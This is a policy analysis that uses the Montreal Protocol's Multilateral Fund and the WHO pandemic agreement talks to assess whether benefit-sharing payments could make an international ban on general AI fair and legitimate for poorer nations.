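| HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045, or 85% by 2047 for India and some other hot countries |

Small exceptions cover essential uses and repairs to old equipment.

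Members of the protocol stopped buying CFCs from countries outside it in 1990 and stopped selling CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from those countries. A country outside the protocol could keep trading if it kept to the limits and reported data to prove it.

### India and China hold out

The 1987 text gave developing countries more time but only a loose promise of aid. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, refused to join. They argued that rich countries had emitted nearly all the CFCs and should pay for the switch to substitutes. The trade restrictions didn't worry them much, since both could make their own CFCs. If hundreds of millions of Indian and Chinese families had bought refrigerators that used CFCs, the emissions could have cancelled out much of the other countries'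 cuts.

The American government opposed a new fund until shortly before members met in London in June 1990. There they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, and the money must come on top of other aid. Rich members contribute according to the scale used for United Nations dues. Seven developing countries and seven others sit on the committee that spends the money, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an American environmental institute.

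Developing countries also kept some leverage after they joined. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 5*, in the current text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, their ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A government that can't meet its limits because the help hasn't come may notify the other members, and nobody may start proceedings against it until they have considered the matter.

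### How to work out an incremental cost

An incremental cost is the difference between what something costs with the ban and what it would have cost without it. If a factory needed a new machine anyway for $200,000, and the version that works without CFCs costs $300,000, only $100,000 counts. For a whole project the sum is roughly

incremental cost = cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited time − savings

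The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists the costs the Multilateral Fund may cover, including equipment, patents, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and the early closure of a plant. If a refrigerator maker spent $250,000 on conversion and $80,000 on more expensive parts in the first year, but saved $50,000 because the new coolant was cheaper, the Fund would pay the net cost of $280,000.

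In 2022, for example, the Multilateral Fund's committee approved $267,885 to convert one production line at Induglob, a refrigerator maker in Ecuador, from an HFC to propane and isobutane (*Decision 91/59*). The line had used 10.42 tonnes of the HFC, so the grant came to about $26 a kilogram. The committee deducted those tonnes from the amount for which Ecuador could later claim help, and the government promised to ban the manufacture and import of similar refrigerators that used the HFC. Induglob had to report its capital costs, running costs and savings in detail.

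The cost of closing a chemical plant is harder to estimate because the owner loses future sales. Four Indian companies made nearly all of the country's CFCs and exported about two-thirds of them. India asked for $250 million to close the plants, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. India then lowered its request to $101 million, the donors offered $59 million, and they settled on $82 million. That is close to the midpoint of the last two offers, so the figure depended more on bargaining than on accounting. The settlement came to about $3,600 per tonne of yearly production, compared with $3,000 for China, which received $150 million for a larger industry.

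### What the money achieved

Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about $110 million a year over 35 years, while rich countries reported $116 billion of climate finance in 2022 alone.

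Countries that used only small amounts of the chemicals, many of them among the poorest, received $350 million, less than a tenth of the funding that the Fund divides between small and large users. Their share was small because the Fund compensates countries for what they have to change, not for being poor.

In 2016, at a meeting in Rwanda, members extended the protocol to HFCs, which many factories had adopted to replace CFCs. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified this Kigali Amendment, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, and projects that the amendment's cuts will avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

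The protocol has also had failures. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese firms using it to make foam, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided illegal workshops, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back. Similarly, the atmosphere now contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. When members met in Kigali in November 2026, they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

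They also cut the Fund's budget to $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the new budget is money left over from earlier. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short.

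### Would the same bargain work for AI?

The deal on CFCs was unusually easy to reach. Substitutes existed or were nearly ready, only a few companies made the chemicals, and the cost of switching could be calculated. The American government had calculated that a phase-out would save its own citizens far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, so paying other countries to join was good value. American and Chinese leaders have not concluded that a ban on superintelligence would benefit their own citizens in this way. If they did, they might think even a very large fund was worth paying for.

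Control over supply is the condition that AI meets best. Because there are so few chipmakers, governments could monitor the supply of chips more easily than that of CFCs. But the illegal use of CFC-11 happened in small foam workshops rather than big chemical plants, and better training methods could likewise let illegal training runs escape notice on small clusters of chips. An illegal training run also releases nothing into the air that a distant station could detect. The illegal foam makers delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but a single hidden project might be enough to build a superintelligence.

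The concentration of chip supply would make an AI ban easier to enforce, but also easier to impose on poorer nations on unfair terms. In 1990 India could refuse to join the Montreal Protocol because it could make CFCs at home, so the rich countries had to offer money. India can't make the most advanced chips today. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and that threat might bring India in without any payment. Poorer nations would do better to bargain together. The small countries that joined the Montreal Protocol got the same right to funding that India and China had held out for.

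An AI treaty could copy the protocol's exception for outsiders who kept to the limits. A government that objected to a council of two might be willing to respect the training caps and admit inspectors. If it could still buy chips, it could refuse to join without its clinics losing computing power. The voting rule would be harder to copy in full, because the Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate and the institute wants officials to be able to change a dangerous limit at once. Members could allow emergency changes for a month or two and require both groups to approve longer ones.

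Supporters of a ban could not accept exempting poorer nations from the training caps, delaying the caps for them by ten years, or excusing them whenever donors failed to pay. They could instead penalize donors that fell behind on their payments, for example by reducing the number of new chips those countries were allowed to buy.

### A loss with no agreed price

Some costs of an AI ban would fit the Fund's formula. Malawi could claim the cost of its enforcement agency, of moving a university's chips into a monitored building, and of the better internet connection that staff would need to use them remotely. The treaty would need a cut-off date, as the Fund has, because otherwise a government might build a data centre to be paid for closing it.

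The gains that poorer nations would forgo under a ban on general AI do not fit the Montreal model. A refrigerator that runs on isobutane keeps food as cold as one that runs on CFCs, so the Multilateral Fund only had to pay the difference in cost. A ban on general AI would prevent models that nobody has built, and there is no other way to get what those models would have provided. Poorer nations together produce about $8 trillion a year. If the White House report's range for AI's effect on output, 1 to 45 per cent, applied to them, they would lose between $80 billion and $3.6 trillion a year, though the range includes gains from existing models that a ban would leave alone. Even the low figure is about 20 times what the Fund has paid out in its history.

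The Indian settlement shows that negotiators can agree on a price without agreeing on the true cost. But India's first request was only about four times the donors' offer, while the highest estimate of the cost of an AI ban is 45 times the lowest. The ozone formula would also pay the wrong people. Most of the money would go to countries like India, whose companies might have trained large models and could show what they had to give up. Malawi has almost no AI projects to close, yet its patients might lose as much as anyone. A fund for AI would have to pay for people's lost opportunities as well as for closed projects.

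### How far existing AI could stand in

The cheaper option is to reduce the loss by providing substitutes. A fund could pay to spread the narrow AI and existing models that a ban would still allow, much as the Multilateral Fund paid for new machinery and for training technicians and customs officers. These tools would be only a partial substitute, since no existing model can take over a research programme on drug-resistant malaria.

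Existing models would also become outdated. A model trained in 2026 would have no information about a medicine approved in 2031. Clinics can partly solve this by giving the model up-to-date guidelines with each question, as Penda does, and the draft treaty would allow limited further training. A fund could pay for both, but neither would make the model much better at reasoning.

Poorer nations would need more secure access than the draft treaty offers, since companies could withdraw their private models at any time. Under Article 10A of the Montreal Protocol, members must take every practicable step to transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries "under fair and most favourable conditions". An equivalent rule for AI might require companies to keep selling access to their existing models at a capped price. The rule could not cover every model, because some, such as Anthropic's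 Mythos, are good at breaking into computer systems.

A substitute may also be restricted later. In 1998 the Fund paid Induglob to replace a CFC with an HFC (Multilateral Fund, 2025), and it later paid the company to give up that HFC. The chemical was good for the ozone layer but turned out to be bad for the climate. Governments might likewise permit today's AI models and later restrict them. Ecuador could go back to the Fund for a second conversion. A poorer nation that accepted existing models as compensation would want a written right to seek more if those models were restricted.

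## Benefit-sharing proposals for AI: could they make a ban legitimate?

Researchers were designing ways to share AI's benefits years before MIRI drafted its treaty. They mostly expected the technology to keep advancing and make its owners rich, so a ban would take away much of what they planned to share. Governments could still pay poorer nations or give them more access to existing AI, but payment wouldn't settle the complaint that somebody else had made the rule.

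### What governments could share, and why they would

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the options into three groups. Governments and companies could share the resources that go into AI, such as chips, data, technical training and knowledge of how to build models. They could widen access to finished models by subsidising them, charging less in poor countries or letting anyone download them. They could also share money from profits or taxes.

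Resources for building AI are hard to use separately, since chips do little for a country without engineers or steady power, and sharing these resources could also help someone build a dangerous model. Access to AI services is easier to provide, but Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. If companies charged less there, customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on roads or nurses instead of AI, but someone has to give it up.

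A government might share AI's benefits to speed up growth in poorer countries, or to help them develop and regulate technology for themselves. It might also share out of self-interest, to win allies and customers or to make access depend on obeying safety rules. Sharing could also calm a race, since a country that expects part of the winnings has less reason to take risks to come first. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving away the technology might instead intensify the race by bringing a lagging country close enough to compete.

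One objection to benefit-sharing is that it may be unnecessary, since markets might spread AI widely without it. This objection is weaker under a ban, because companies would keep selling existing models but could not sell new ones that nobody is allowed to train.

Other researchers argue that poorer nations have a right to a share of the benefits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use it for free.

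A company that was holding back a safe and useful model when a ban began would be in the Chamberlens' position. The claim is harder to apply to a model that nobody has built. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base the claim on five arguments, and the one from human rights is strongest where people need a technology to secure basics such as health. They think most uses of AI do not yet meet that test. On this argument, a ban today would rarely deny anyone a basic right, but it might if it prevented the only feasible cure for a disease.

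*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) mentions two more reasons for sharing. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should get some of the benefit. The second is that sharing can be part of a deal. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, users of genetic resources broadly share the benefits with the countries that supply them. A ban that worked would weaken the first reason by removing much of the risk. The second would still apply, because poorer nations would be complying with the ban in return for benefits.

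### Plans that depend on AI's success

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of the world's output. One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, several times the largest profit any company has made. Companies would make the promise early, while it cost them nothing. Under a ban, the clause would probably never pay out, because companies could not build the systems expected to produce the windfall.

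OpenAI once had a similar rule. It capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. Dennis and colleagues reported that the company was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors, and it did so later in 2025.

Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends internationally. Its advantage is that it would pay out most when AI was disrupting the most jobs. But much of the price of these shares reflects hopes for better models, so a ban could make the fund lose value just when poorer nations were giving up general AI.

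Governments could also build advanced AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory founded by treaty, whose members would influence the research and share the results. MIRI's draft would also stop a joint laboratory. But during the ban, governments could still agree on who would join it and what share each member would get, so that poorer nations would already have a claim if the work resumed.

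A tax on AI use would still bring in money under a ban, because people would go on using the models they had. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies bill to customers. The country where the customer is would collect it, even if the model ran in a data centre abroad. Cloud companies would check the token counts that AI companies reported. If they could not verify a count, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use. Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

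This tax would raise very little for the poorest countries. If 5 per cent of the 600 million people in low-income countries each spent $10 a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $30 million, or five cents for each person in those countries. A clinic that downloaded a model and ran it on its own computer would pay no tax on it. A common fund would have to collect money where most of the spending is. If companies sold $200 billion of AI services a year, a 10 per cent levy would raise $20 billion to divide among poorer nations.

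A government doesn't necessarily need better AI to pay for benefit-sharing. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how productive AI must become before the United States could afford a payment to all its citizens worth 11 per cent of national output. If the government captures about 15 per cent of the income from automation, AI must make automated work 5.6 times as productive as it was before AI. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. For a smaller payment, worth a share b of output, the requirement falls to

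required productivity = (requirement at 11 per cent) × (b / 0.11)^0.66

A payment of 1 per cent of American output, roughly $300 billion a year, would then require productivity only about 1.15 times its level before AI. At the higher rate of capture, it would require no gain from AI. Nayebi had payments to Americans in mind, and the model's income includes earnings from ordinary machines and software. Governments already tax those earnings and spend the revenue. Still, the result suggests that a government could afford a large fund under a ban if it taxed more heavily or spent less on other things.

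### What is left to share under a ban

| What governments or companies could share | How easily they could take it back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Models that anyone can download | Not at all, once users have a copy | They become outdated |
| Access to private models | Overnight | Some are too dangerous to sell widely |
| Computing power for running models | Quickly, if the owner can switch the chips off remotely | Users need electricity and a connection |
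| Narrow AI for health and farming | Not at all, if users hold the program | It can't do a whole job |
| Posts in safety research | When the contract ends | They may draw scientists abroad |
| Seats on governing bodies | Only by changing the treaty | They bring no income |
| Money | At every budget, unless donors pay in advance | Donors have other uses for it |
| A share in AI built after the ban | Easily, unless its owners are bound in advance | Nobody knows when the ban will end |

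Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk options, chiefly digital infrastructure and AI applications for specific problems in health, farming and public services. A ban would allow nearly all of these. Governments could therefore begin sharing benefits before anyone signed a treaty, and poorer nations could see whether the help arrived.

Computing power for running models may be the cheapest item on the list. Roodman and Bye estimate that a hard question cost about 0.04 cents to answer in mid-2026. At that price, a hundred answers a year for each of the 3.6 billion people in poorer nations would cost about $144 million, or four cents a person. Long conversations, speech and languages with little training data would cost more. Connecting people to the internet would cost far more than the answers, since only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online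 in 2023.

Safety research would matter more under a ban, because lifting the ban would depend on it. Posts for researchers from poorer nations would bring those countries skills and salaries, and would give governments such as Malawi's or Bangladesh's their own experts to judge whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. If all the laboratories were in California and Beijing, the posts might speed up emigration. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A laboratory in Nairobi or Bengaluru would avoid some of that loss, though its staff would need security checks, since methods for controlling a powerful model may also help someone build one.

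### How the size of a fund depends on the loss assumed

A fund meant to replace the income that poorer nations would forgo needs an estimate of that income. One way to calculate it is

yearly loss = output × AI's effect on output × share of that effect that needs better models

The table uses $8 trillion as poorer nations' yearly output and shows results under three sets of assumptions. The figures for AI's effect are the two ends of the White House range and a middle figure close to the International Monetary Fund researchers' high forecast. The shares in the third column are guesses, because no forecast provides them.

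| Case | AI's effect on output after ten years | Share that needs better models | Loss in the tenth year | Loss per person | Share of rich countries' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 25% | $20 billion | $6 | 0.03% |
| Middle | 3% | 50% | $120 billion | $33 | 0.17% |
| High | 45% | 90% | $3.2 trillion | $900 | 4.6% |

The high case would cost about 160 times as much as the low one. Rich countries could easily afford the low case. The middle case would cost about a quarter of what they would give if they all met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. No government would pay for the high case, which would take nearly 5 per cent of rich countries' output.

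Critics who expect general AI to transform poor economies are in effect assuming something like the high case. If they are right, no realistic fund could make up for the loss, because rich countries would also forgo similar gains and so have no new wealth to pay with. Supporters of a ban who offer a fund therefore have to argue that the gains to poorer nations would be modest or slow to arrive, or that protection from catastrophe is worth the loss the fund can't cover.

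The payments could start small and grow. If AI's effect built up evenly over the decade, the middle case would cost $12 billion in the first year and $660 billion over all ten. Payments that rose every year would give the countries making them a reason to invest in safety research so that the ban could end. They would also tempt those countries to call the research finished too early, so the countries that pay should not decide when to lift the ban.

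Income figures also leave out deaths, and $33 cannot compensate a mother whose child would have survived with a better malaria drug. But even the fund in the low case could prevent other deaths, since it would be about four times the whole funding gap for malaria programmes.

### The pandemic agreement as a test

Governments are negotiating a similar exchange in public health. Wealthy countries bought up the first COVID-19 vaccines, and poorer ones could not get enough even for health workers. Namibia reminded other governments that people in developing countries had buried relatives while vaccines "sat unused in warehouses elsewhere", according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to prevent a repeat. Countries would quickly share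 samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that joined the system would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to the organization during a pandemic, donating at least half of that.

The governments left the detailed terms to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. They began negotiating the annex in July 2025 and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. In November, after their ninth round of talks, they still meant to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

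Governments disagree about what companies must promise, and when. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where countries would keep the pathogen data and when a company's duty to share would begin. Under the African countries' model, the data would stay with the countries or regions that collected it, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with the World Health Organization before using it. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with officials negotiating the rest with each company later. More than 80 states had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

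Poorer countries have made contracts their main demand. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round stressed them. When talks resumed in November, Algeria said on behalf of African countries that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said the group did not want its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity.

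Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* attributes part of the delay over the pandemic agreement's annex to the agreement itself, which has no firm duties to share technology and know-how. Negotiators postponed that argument and had to face it again in the annex. An AI treaty that set training caps first and left the benefits until later would probably face the same problem. Poorer nations would also have less leverage than they have in the pathogen talks, where they can hold out for better terms because the pandemic agreement cannot take effect without the annex. Training caps would bind them from the first day.

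Supporters of a ban could not accept delaying caps for years until an annex was ready. They could write a minimum payment and a formula for raising it into the treaty itself, and settle the spending details later.

Even over pathogens, poorer nations may have less bargaining power than they hope. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that companies can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, and that nobody can easily prove which source a vaccine came from. Love would enforce sharing when a company asks a government for permission to sell its product, because governments have reliable power over companies then. The same approach could work for AI. The European Union, for example, could require any company that sold AI there to pay into a fund or supply poorer nations at a capped price, without having to trace which country's data or minerals had gone into a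 model. Poorer nations would still depend on governments with large markets, though they could set the same condition together in their own markets.

The pandemic talks also show the danger of separate deals. The South Centre's *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)* (2026) recommends that countries share pathogens mainly through one system with common rules. Under an AI treaty, the United States might offer India generous access in return for its signature and leave Malawi with whatever remained. A clause entitling every poorer member to the best terms given to any of them would prevent that.

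The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and the other members are continuing without it. A ban on general AI could not work without the United States, which has most of the leading companies and computing power. American negotiators could therefore demand a smaller benefit-sharing fund as a condition of joining, and the other governments would find it hard to refuse.

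### Making promises hard to withdraw

A benefit that donors later withdraw can leave a country worse off than if it had never received it. Suppose Malawi trained fewer clinical officers because an AI assistant let each of them see more patients. If the company providing the assistant then cut off access, Malawi would have too few officers to make up for the loss. Dennis and colleagues also worry that a foreign government could threaten a cut-off to force other policies on a country that depended on its AI.

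The most dependable benefits are the ones a donor can't take back. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if US policy changes. A treaty could also require companies to deposit copies of their private models with a neutral body, which would run them for poorer nations if the companies stopped selling access. The body would need very good security, and some models would be too dangerous to include.

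The money is safest if donors pay it before the ban begins. If the fund earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, a deposit of about $90 billion would cover the low case for ten years, and about $540 billion would cover the middle case. Governments rarely pay that far ahead, partly because voters prefer to spend the money at home. A levy on AI sales would be easier to sustain if companies paid it straight to the fund. A parliament could still repeal the levy, but would have to do so openly instead of quietly paying less each year.

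Binding contracts, like those that poorer countries want for vaccines, would let a fund sue a company that broke its commitments. They work less well against governments, which can usually ignore a foreign court. Governments would be more likely to keep their commitments if other members could respond to a default by withholding something they wanted.

Even if the money is secure, a government might spend it on its supporters or on a data centre in the capital. Dennis and colleagues note that donors could pay citizens directly, but that outsiders would then be deciding how to distribute wealth inside another country. A compromise is to give governments part of the money for public services and divide the rest equally among the population. In the middle case, half of the fund would be about $17 a person a year, about 2 per cent of the average income in a low-income country but nearly 5 per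 cent of the income of somebody living on a dollar a day.

Free access to AI can also favour those who are already doing well, as several of the field trials found. Irwin and colleagues describe another danger, familiar from states where governments live on oil income instead of taxes and so have less reason to look after their citizens. Treaty payments would be too small to have that effect in most countries. But in low-income countries, a payment of $33 a person would equal about 4 per cent of output, which could make a government more dependent on its donors than on its voters.

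### Consent, a voice and a fair outcome

People can object to a ban because they never agreed to it, because they have no say in how it works, or because it leaves them worse off than others. A benefit-sharing fund addresses only the third objection, and proposals for sharing AI's benefits differ in how much they address the other two.

| Design | Consent to the rule | Voice in running it | Fair outcome |
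|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | States may refuse, but members would normally stop selling them AI chips | Only the United States and China decide | No promised help |
| Belfield's chip agreement | States may refuse, but lose imports of the most advanced chips | Limited, with the strongest models in a project led by the United States | Chips, and a share of benefits through an international agency |
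| Joint laboratory | States join by treaty | Members influence the research | Members share the results |
| Windfall Clause | Companies decide whether to promise | None guaranteed | Cash, but only if profits are vast |
| Tax on AI use | Each government decides | Each government spends its own revenue | Most money goes where people use AI most |

The joint laboratory comes closest to meeting all three objections, but its members would have little to share until the ban ended.

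Payment can help win consent, as it did when India and China joined the agreement on ozone. But a signature counts as consent only if the country could have refused. Suppose a country's prospects are worth 100 today. If richer states offer it 110 for signing and otherwise leave it alone, its signature is good evidence that it prefers the deal. If they first cut off its chips, so that refusing would leave it with 60, and then offer 90, it will also sign, but it will be worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues describe this method of coercion, in which a powerful state imposes new trade controls and then offers to ease them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead.

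Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody needs a country's consent to stop it from endangering everyone else. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, the danger justifies enforcing the training caps on states that never agreed to them, but not denying chips to a state that keeps to the caps and admits inspectors, or keeping other members off the council.

MIRI's researchers seem to expect a ban to be legitimate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (P. Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "international legitimacy" among the advantages of a worldwide halt and slower benefits among its disadvantages. It mentions benefit-sharing only as a subject for further research. But covering the whole world doesn't by itself make a halt legitimate, because the countries it covers may have had no part in the decision.

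Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to help govern it, though they think people probably have both. A country can have either one without the other. Suppose the fund paid Malawi in full, and in 2035 the council decided that the model in Malawi's clinics had become too dangerous to run. Malawi would have its money but no vote on the decision and no way to appeal. If Malawi had a vote and no fund, it could object but might not be able to afford a replacement.

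Many poorer countries have no seat in these discussions. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven international AI agreements and initiatives. The G7 countries, with 9 per cent of the world's people, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Adding seats to a council costs almost nothing compared with even the smallest fund in the table. A larger council might act more slowly, but MIRI's draft would allow emergency changes to the limits without waiting for it.

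A fair payment could give people a good reason to accept a ban they had no part in making, at least for a while. That reason would weaken if the payments fell behind, the losses were larger than expected, or the ban lasted longer than promised. Poorer nations would need a vote to correct the terms when that happened. If they could get only a seat or a fund at first, a seat with real power might be worth more, because they could use it to ask for the fund later.
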